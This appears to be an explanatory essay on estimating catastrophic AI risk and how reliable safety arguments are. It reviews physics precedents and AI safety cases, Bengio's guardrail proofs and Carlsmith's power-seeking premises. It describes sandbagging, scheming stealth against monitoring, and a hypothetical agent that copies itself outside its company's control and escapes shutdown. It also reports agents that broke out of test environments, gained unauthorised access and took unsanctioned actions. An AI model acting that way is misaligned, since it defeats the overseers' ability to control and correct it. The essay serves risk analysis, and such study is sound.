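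The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. One option is to use the risk a reader would have assumed before seeing the argument. An argument with a 10% chance of a flaw can then reduce that risk by at most a factor of ten. Someone who started at 1% could not get below 1 in 1,000. To get below 1 in 10,000, they would need an argument with less than a 1% chance of a flaw.

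One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues answer that this is true of mid-range estimates, but that almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Another objection is that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and readers should in that case take the report at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

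### How often careful arguments are wrong

Retractions give a rough idea of how often published research contains serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flaws are never noticed, so the true rate is probably higher. Smaller errors are much more common: in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained a mistake. Most were rounding or copying mistakes, and few such mistakes would overturn a safety argument.

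An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. A model fails when it leaves out something that matters in the case at hand. A calculation error led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

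The chance that the argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If these are 99%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a flaw is about 12%. In an AI safety argument, the calculations are often the easiest part to check. The theory might be that a system needs some particular ability to cause a disaster, and the model includes the assumption that tests resemble real use. More testing of the same kind does little to check the theory or the model.

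### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have had to argue at least three times that an unprecedented experiment would not destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the design of an atomic bomb, suggested that its explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose as radiation, and concluded that the losses would always be greater, so any reaction would die out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first test. They still wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis.

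The number attached to this episode has a doubtful origin. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million, and that they had calculated it to be slightly lower. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. If Buck's account is right, Compton had a risk threshold for an event that had never happened. But the three-in-a-million figure does not follow from the 1946 argument. In that argument the losses exceed the gains at any temperature, so the chance of ignition was zero if the physics was right, and the only risk was that the physics was wrong.

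Experts can rely on a flawed model even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, designers from Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of the bomb's lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

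### The collider arguments

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied with the cosmic ray argument. Particles from space, many with more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them.

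The argument needs care because cosmic-ray and collider collisions differ. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed and may pass through without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which is more dangerous. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to derive an upper bound on the risk, 1 in 500 million per year of operation. With 6.5 billion people then alive, this bound still allows 13 expected deaths a year.

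Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the derivation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. The physicist Adrian Kent found mistakes in how versions of the paper and Brookhaven's own safety report stated the probabilities. These may have been only typing errors, but people were relying on the figures to judge whether the collider was safe.

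Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more serious gap in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The safety argument had treated Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the observation selection effect, since nobody could have observed a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this by using the date Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late, which suggests such disasters are rare. Their corrected bound was one in a trillion per year. RHIC was safer than the original bound required, but its reviewers had missed a flaw in the case for running it for five years. The new bound also depends on a complex model of when planets form, and the chance that this model is flawed must be far above one in a trillion.

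For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main worry was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had published no odds of this by 2017, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, which runs the collider, spoke in a talk of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. The written analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings is more persuasive because it has three lines of defence:

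- Several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once.
- If they did not, they should keep their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

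If each line of argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. A shared weakness would make this much more likely, as it would with safeguard layers. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance that physicists misunderstand gravity in a way that invalidates all three would raise the figure to about 1 in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not settle the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments like the report's were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. Most physicists would probably put that chance far below 0.15%, because the disaster would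 require several separate surprises. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but nobody would have survived the disaster to report it.

### What the physicists had

The cosmic ray argument works because cosmic rays have already supplied vastly more trials without a disaster than any laboratory could. Even the rule of three therefore gives a very low upper bound on the risk. Advanced AI has no comparable record. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier models, which covers only a few years and weaker systems.

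Protons also behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying them, and a collision at a given energy in 2026 is like one a billion years ago. AI models change every few months, attackers adapt to the safeguards, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The physicists could use equations that had passed precise tests elsewhere to calculate how a black hole would grow. AI researchers have no theory that predicts from a model's size and training whether it will deceive its developers. Finally, the collider debate concerned three specific disasters, each with a known mechanism, whereas there is no agreed complete list of the ways a general-purpose AI could cause harm.

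AI developers can copy some of the physicists' methods. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, using separate models to estimate the same risk, and having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the method predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. An AI developer could do this with minor incidents, such as agents that delete files without permission.

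### A safety case that outsiders took apart

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is structured like the black-hole argument and contains no probability. According to the safety case, a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness to understand its own circumstances and how people monitor it. Tests suggested that the model did not have both, so it could not cause severe harm in this way.

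*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and listing some of its weaknesses. DeepMind had supported its premise about stealth by claiming that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers rejected the premise, citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither, only an analogy between people and machines.

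The reviewers then judged that the test results moderately supported a narrow claim, that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks. The results only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers noted that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and that tools or a long memory might give a deployed model abilities that the tested one lacked.

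The reviewers put no numbers on this evidence because they considered the inputs too subjective, but an invented example shows what "weak" can mean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. A model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail them 50% of the time, because it might hide the ability. After the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls only to 5.5%. To bring that chance down to 1 in 10,000, failure would have to be about 1,100 times as likely for a model without the ability as for one with it. If a model with the ability fails half the time, that ratio can be at most 2.

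DeepMind had acknowledged several unresolved objections but judged that its case would hold for the near future. It did not estimate how much risk those objections left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms hold it to a standard that DeepMind never claimed to meet, though the finding about weak evidence would still apply.

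### RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a case that contains numbers. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, at any time during the life of the products that contain the agent's code.

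The team divides the allowance among the possible sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Allowance | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

The three allowances add up to 1 in 10,000. This upper bound still holds if the branches overlap somewhat, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high, but it fails if a scenario belongs to no branch. Three quarters of the total allowance goes to branches that the team left out of its project, so the case as written covers only the remaining quarter.

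The quarter of the risk allowance assigned to scheming has to cover two routes. The agent could write harmful code for the robots, or it could interfere with RobotCorp's own systems, for instance by diverting money. Barrett and colleagues have not yet divided the allowance between these routes, but their claim about the robots' code already uses all of it. If interference with company systems were just as likely to cause harm, the total risk from scheming would be 1 in 20,000, and the overall risk would rise to 1 in 8,000.

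For the robots' code, the case relies on checks that catch bad code before it enters the product and on physical limits that software cannot override. It also keeps DeepMind's inability argument for now, though the team expects to drop it. The case gives no number for how often the checks must work, so the figures here are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent attempts serious sabotage during the three months. The checks and the physical limits could then both fail at most 1 time in 400. They would meet that limit if each failed 1 time in 20, independently. According to the case, failures might also be shared, because checking tools that the agent helped build might miss exactly what the agent gets wrong.

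The team's table of open problems lists "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment" for the case's main target. Nobody worked out why 1 in 10,000 was the right limit, so the smaller figures derived from it are no better justified. A company could derive a target by starting from an accepted limit for injuries at work, but it would also have to consider who else uses the agent. If 10,000 companies each just met the 1 in 10,000 target, on average one of them would suffer unacceptable harm every three months.

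The evidence for the new safeguards does not exist yet either. Barrett and colleagues therefore sensibly used the incomplete case to ask whether RobotCorp should pay for the safeguards and tests that might later justify deployment, instead of whether it may deploy the agent. If RobotCorp had deployed the agent based on this case, most of the risk would have come from possible errors in the argument. A 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw and a 1 in 500 chance of harm if there was one (again invented) give a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, which already equals the limit.

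Barrett and Bloomfield also took part in the review of DeepMind's case, so the two papers' agreement about its faults is not independent confirmation. But they add that RobotCorp could not have relied on the case even if it had been sound, because it assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model.

### A guardrail with a proven bound

Some researchers hope to replace arguments of this kind with mathematical proofs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI agent's action if the chance of harm might be too high. The true chance is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The guardrail therefore considers many theories and updates the probability of each as data come in. It estimates the chance of harm under each plausible theory and bases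 its decision on the highest estimate.

The difficulty is deciding which theories count as plausible. The paper ranks them by probability and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
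| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 20% |

If α is 10%, the guardrail excludes theory C and gives 1%, which is less cautious than the weighted average of 1.3%. If α is 4%, it includes C and gives 20%.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm stays at or below the reported chance at every step, if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%. If the true theory started at 1 in 1,000, α must be below 1 in 20,000, so the guardrail has to take account of theories that are almost certainly wrong. As a result, it may block nearly everything. A second theorem needs only one cautious theory, but it requires data drawn independently from an unchanging source, and its guarantee holds only after some unspecified amount of data.

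Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options and an unusually high reward makes the game explode. The guardrail prevented most explosions when α was small but rejected almost every action, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. The game had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so the researchers knew the true theory's starting probability. Outside the game, nobody can check that α is small enough, because that requires knowing the starting probability of the true theory, which nobody has identified. If the true theory is not on the list, the bound does not apply.

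The bound also covers only one action at a time. If a guardrail allows any action with up to a one in a million chance of harm, and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the chance of harm over a year could be as high as about 31%. A company with a yearly limit would have to divide it by the number of actions in a year, which would make a cautious guardrail block even more actions. The paper lists other unsolved problems, such as how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates.

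### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The guardrail itself might be dangerous if the AI system inside it had its own goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would separate established facts from things people have merely said. The training would never reward the system for what happened after someone used its predictions, a condition they call consequence-invariance. They argue that a system trained this way could predict what a schemer would do without having any reason to scheme.

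Their theorem bounds the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by similar training error. C is the factor by which training may increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These values are illustrative, because the paper argues that both factors are small without measuring either. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few random predictors would do this, and training does not push them toward it. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so nearly all the doubt is about the sizes of C and R.

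Here, a predictor is "dangerous" if using it with the guardrail in place raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set allowance, compared with a system that never answers. An allowance of 0.69 lets the odds double. That would raise a baseline risk of one in a million to about two in a million, and a baseline risk of 10% to about 18%. A developer with an absolute limit on marginal risk would therefore have to choose the allowance separately for each harm.

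The theorem also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data do not reveal a hazard, a predictor can meet the definition of safe and still contribute to a disaster. Bengio and colleagues leave out misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, attacks through malicious inputs, and agents that other people build on the predictor. These exclusions cover much of the risk that company frameworks and state laws address.

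| Assumption | Which guarantee needs it | Status for present systems |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory is among those considered | Guardrail bound | Unverified, and perhaps impossible to verify |
| The system can compute each theory's probability accurately | Guardrail bound | Unsolved for realistic theories |
| Training never rewards the effects of outputs | Disinterested predictor | False for models trained on human approval |
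| Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar error | Disinterested predictor | Argued, with no measured value |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Disinterested predictor | Argued, with no measured value |

The third row rules out a direct application to today's leading chatbots, whose developers reward them for answers that people prefer. A developer would have to build a new kind of system, and the 2026 paper specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no procedure for it. The paper also concedes that outsiders could hardly confirm consequence-invariance by observing how a finished system behaves.

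Ord and colleagues' formula also applies to a proof, because a correct proof rules out errors of calculation but not errors in the model or theory. Suppose a developer built such a system and derived a bound of one in a million. If there were a 5% chance that one of the assumptions failed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it did, the developer could claim a risk of about 1 in 2,000, five times above a limit of 1 in 10,000. Further work on the proof would not change that figure, but evidence that cut the 5% to below 1% would bring the risk under the limit.

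## Arguing that the risk exceeds a stated percentage

Someone who claims that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 has to account for every way the harm could happen. Someone who claims that it is above 1 in 10,000 can pick one way and ignore the rest, as long as that one is likely enough by itself. Call the harm H and the chosen route A. The harm happens either with A or without it, so

P(H) = P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given not A) × P(not A).

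The last term can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the total smaller:

P(H) ≥ P(H given A) × P(A).

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly divide the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts. One covers worldwide disasters from which humanity does not recover, and the other covers outcomes without such a disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. They point out that the two parts add up to the total under the rules of probability, even if the causes are not independent. An analyst who wants the total must estimate both parts, but one who wants a lower bound can drop whichever is harder to estimate. Omitting a scenario therefore only makes a lower bound more cautious, but it can make an upper bound too low.

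One route to harm is enough to show that the risk exceeds the limit only if the limit counts just the harms that AI causes. A regulator might instead limit the net change in danger, so that harms AI prevents offset harms it causes. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe through cyberattacks and removes 0.3 points by helping to stop epidemics. The overall danger has fallen, but a critic who looked only at cyberattacks would think it had risen. To show that a model exceeds a net limit, the critic also has to put an upper bound on how much danger the model removes, which is as hard as covering every route to harm.

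### Chains of steps

Most routes to a disaster have several steps. With two steps before the harm, the formula becomes

P(H) ≥ P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(H given A₁ and A₂).

Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so it already accounts for any dependence between them. The steps therefore don't have to be independent, whereas the fuel depot calculation requires independent safeguards because it multiplies failure rates that engineers measured separately.

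In a hypothetical case, a company runs AI agents on its own computers. The risk limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the agents cause an event that kills more than 1,000 people and would not have happened without them. A critic describes one way this could happen and estimates a minimum probability for each step.

| Step within the year | Floor | Half the floor |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to computers outside the company's control | 20% | 10% |
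| If so, nobody shuts the copies down for at least 30 days | 10% | 5% |
| If both happen, the copies cause an event of that size | 5% | 2.5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.0125% |

The result, 0.1%, is ten times the limit. Halving all three floors gives 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000, which is still above it. The result would also remain above the limit if the critic had overstated any one floor by almost a factor of ten. But if the critic has no floor for one of the steps, the floor for the whole route is zero, however good the evidence for the other two.

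A possible flaw in the argument weakens a lower bound less than an upper bound. If the critic's reasoning has a 50% chance of being unsound, the lower bound falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is still five times the 0.01% limit. The same doubt would make an upper bound of one in a million unusable, because the risk could be much larger if the argument is flawed.

A critic who identifies several routes to catastrophe can add their lower bounds only if no two routes can lead to the same catastrophe. Three such routes with lower bounds of 0.004% each give a total of 0.012%, just above the limit. If all three might describe the same event, the critic has shown only that the risk is at least 0.004%. A developer adding up routes for an upper bound doesn't need this condition, because the bound still holds if an event is counted twice.

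### Conditional claims and the break-even belief

In the example, the risk if an agent escapes is at least 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. That is fifty times the limit, but the actual risk also depends on how likely an escape is. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 gets a risk of 1 in 200,000 for the whole route, which is well within the limit.

Many arguments for AI risk show only what would happen if certain conditions held. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with a fixed goal that rewards outcomes, such as curing a disease, however the agent achieves them. It gives conditions under which almost any such goal leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophic outcome, because specifying what its designers want would take an impractical amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe.

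The proof does not establish how likely its conditions are to hold. A risk figure based on it would require a lower bound on the chance that someone builds such a capable agent, gives it a fixed goal of this kind and fails to constrain it, and that the paper's other conditions hold in the real world. Marklund and colleagues also define a catastrophe as a result below a cut-off on the designer's own scale of value, so estimating a number of deaths would take a further step.

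When people disagree about A, it helps to calculate how likely A would have to be for the limit to be exceeded. Setting the product equal to the limit gives the break-even belief:

P(A) = threshold ÷ P(H given A).

| Risk if A is true | Break-even belief for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Break-even belief for a limit of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% |
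| 0.1% | 10% | None is high enough |

If A being true would mean a 1% risk of disaster, anyone who gives A more than a 1% chance must accept that the overall risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose A is the claim that a model recognises safety tests and behaves better in them than elsewhere. One engineer thinks this is 5% likely and another thinks it is 60% likely. Their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because both estimates are above 1%. To argue that the risk is within the limit, the developer would have to show that A is less than 1% likely or less dangerous than it seems. A lack of evidence for A would not be enough, since a test that couldn't detect A would also produce no evidence.

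### When the steps were estimated separately

Specialists often estimate each step by itself, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying such numbers doesn't give a lower bound. The chance that at least one of two events fails to happen is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

If event A has a 90% chance and event B has an 80% chance, the chance that both happen is at least 70%. It is 72% if they are independent. For more events, the minimum is the sum of their probabilities minus one less than the number of events, or zero if the result is negative.

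If three events have separate probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, the probability of all three happening together could be as low as zero. They might never coincide, for instance if companies are slow to shut down rogue software only in years when none has escaped. The separate figures multiply to 0.1%, but a critic who has only those figures has not shown that the joint risk is above zero. The critic would need conditional estimates to show that.

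The formula is more useful when every probability is high, as the critic's confidence in each floor should be. If the critic is 95% sure of each of the three floors, the chance that all three are right is at least 85%, even if the critic's errors are related. The floor for the whole route is then 0.85 × 0.1%, or 0.085%. With six floors at the same confidence, the formula guarantees only a 70% chance that all six are right.

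### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this form is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2022) wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The calculation concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

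| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power against their designers' wishes, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that would not | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
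| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, even if people survive it. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to above 10%. The note gives only the new total. One way to get close to it is to treat the first two premises as certain and keep the other four numbers, which gives 9.9%.

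Carlsmith calls estimates built on these premises "lower bounds" because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the six numbers are his best guesses and could easily be too high. Their product is therefore a point estimate of the risk from one route, and the true risk from that route could be lower.

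To turn the product into a lower bound, he would have to replace each best guess with a minimum. Low values for the premises gave him about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The closest his report comes to a lower bound is "at least 1% by 2070", but that holds only if his low values are low enough, and not everyone would agree that they are. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the report, gave the third premise 0.1% and the whole argument 0.00002%. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, put the overall risk above 77%.

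A six-step estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. Reducing each of Carlsmith's numbers by a quarter lowers the product from 5.1% to 0.9%. Halving them all divides it by 64, to 0.08%, whereas halving every floor in the three-step example divided the result by only eight. A critic who wants a lower bound should therefore use as few steps as the evidence allows.

A 1% risk spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 is about 0.02% a year, twice a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. But this estimate covers every developer in the world, so it would not show that any particular company had exceeded its own limit. An even spread is also unrealistic, because the danger would be concentrated in the years after such systems exist.

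*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rewrites the premises as separate claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. This makes it easier to see what evidence would support each one. Carlsmith wrote that early agents that broke out of contained environments or gained unauthorised access to resources would be a "warning shot", and important evidence about how well developers can control what their systems seek. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both. That supports the third premise, but its effect on the fourth is less clear, because a warning may also lead people to take precautions, which Carlsmith gave as one reason the fourth premise might be false.

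### What Hubinger and Hinton said

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

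The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about that figure. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports his answer. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* and DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* report the somewhat different figures he gave in two later interviews.

| Who, and where | Event | Period | Figure |
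|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, on X | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton, to the BBC | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hinton, to NDTV | AI causes catastrophic harm | None given | 10–20% |
| Hinton, to *The Guardian* | AI causes human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |

Hinton's last two figures are similar but concern different events. Catastrophic harm includes much more than extinction, so giving both the same percentage would imply that nearly every AI catastrophe kills everyone.

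Journalists changed the meaning of Hubinger's figure as they repeated it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030 and attributed the forecast to the researcher who had resigned. The earlier deadline raises the implied yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.6%. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reported the figure as "somewhere around a 10% chance", which turned a minimum into a point estimate.

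Hubinger's sentence includes an event, a period and a minimum probability, which is more than most such statements include. It provides no evidence and no account of how the event would happen, so a regulator could not tell which step to check. The figure is also about 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, so a regulator who gave it just a 1% chance of being right would put the risk at about the limit. The same reasoning would work for any sufficiently alarming number from anyone. The regulator therefore needs a reason to give the figure that 1% chance, such as a worked-out account of how the event would happen or the forecaster's record on similar questions, and the sentence provides neither.

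Hinton called his 10–20% figure more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, and told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. In the *Guardian* interview, he said he wasn't predicting anything and wanted to convey that the danger was serious. He said people would refuse to get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He came closer to stating a minimum when he said, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

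Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, replied that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports. That is a fair description of Hinton's figure, and Hinton more or less agrees. But Huang has also put the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at 0%. That claim rules out every possible route to disaster, so it needs far more evidence than a claim that the risk exceeds some small number. Hinton answered that nobody could calculate the risk accurately and that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development. The profit motive is a reason to check Huang's arguments, but it doesn't refute them. GZERO Media similarly points out that the companies issuing the warnings benefit when investors think their products are powerful.

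### Do long chains understate the risk?

Some people distrust any estimate that multiplies many probabilities. Carlsmith lists three reasons, and mentions that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they assign the later ones too low a probability. They are also reluctant to assign any premise a very high probability. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

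Each of these pushes the product down. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 80% can give a chain of six premises at most 26%, a chain of ten at most 11% and a chain of twenty at most 1.2%, whatever the subject. This is a serious fault in a point estimate, but a lower bound remains true if the real risk is higher, though it may be too low to be useful. A small product is therefore not evidence that the risk is small.

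Carlsmith tried to correct for the number of premises by compressing his argument into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, since he had grown used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warns that a short argument can obscure how many things must go wrong.

### Are floors just guesses?

A lower bound on the risk is still a judgement, but it is easier to defend than a point estimate because it is wrong only if the true risk is lower. An engineer who can't say whether a risk is 15% or 60% may have good grounds for saying that it is above 5%.

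Tests can also supply floors for some steps. In the AISI test where 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet, the 95% interval started at about 4.5%. A critic could use 4.5% as the floor for that step in similar tasks and settings. Floors for the later steps would still depend on specialists' estimates, and overconfident specialists will set floors too high, just as they set ranges too narrow. Asking them questions with known answers can reveal whether they do this.

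### Vivid scenarios

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. A critic who describes an AI disaster hour by hour may therefore get higher probability estimates from the same specialists than one who names only the main steps.

A related error is to let A change its meaning between the estimate of its probability and the estimate of the risk if it happens. Suppose A is "an agent gets out of its test environment". After July 2026, a critic could reasonably give this a high probability for the coming year. Asked for the risk if it happens, a specialist may picture a hostile agent that spreads around the world, and answer 1%. But if nine in ten escapes are minor and carry no such risk, the risk given A is 0.1%, and the critic has overstated the floor tenfold. Both estimates must cover every case that counts as A,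 including minor escapes.

Anyone arguing that the risk exceeds a stated percentage must also allow for how people would respond. Optimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times argue that past fears, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, mostly didn't come true because people noticed the problems and fixed them. Someone who assumes that nobody would intervene will set the minimum probability for the last step of a scenario too high.

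Two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of doom argue in a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay that the debate has concentrated on far-fetched extinction stories and neglected the harm people could do with AI. They say that every high-profile incident of AI misbehaviour occurred in tests designed to find the models' limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards used in its commercial products. Others then extrapolated from these incidents to commercial products. A critic of a commercial product therefore cannot simply take a lower bound on its risk from such a test.

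The essay also criticizes a 2025 RAND study of ways AI could cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. The essay questions why an AI that could commandeer factories on that scale could not also make more warheads. This check is useful for any chain of steps, because an ability the critic grants the AI in one scenario should be available in the others.

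The Breakthrough Journal essay advises examining the actual pathways to catastrophe, the assumptions and the mathematics. A lower bound on the risk, derived in explicit steps, lets readers do that. The essay also rejects human extinction as the standard for judging AI safety, because a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived. A limit set at 1,000 deaths fits that view well, and a critic can describe how ordinary misuse could cause that many deaths without making any claim about AI systems' goals.

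### Do the numbers mislead?

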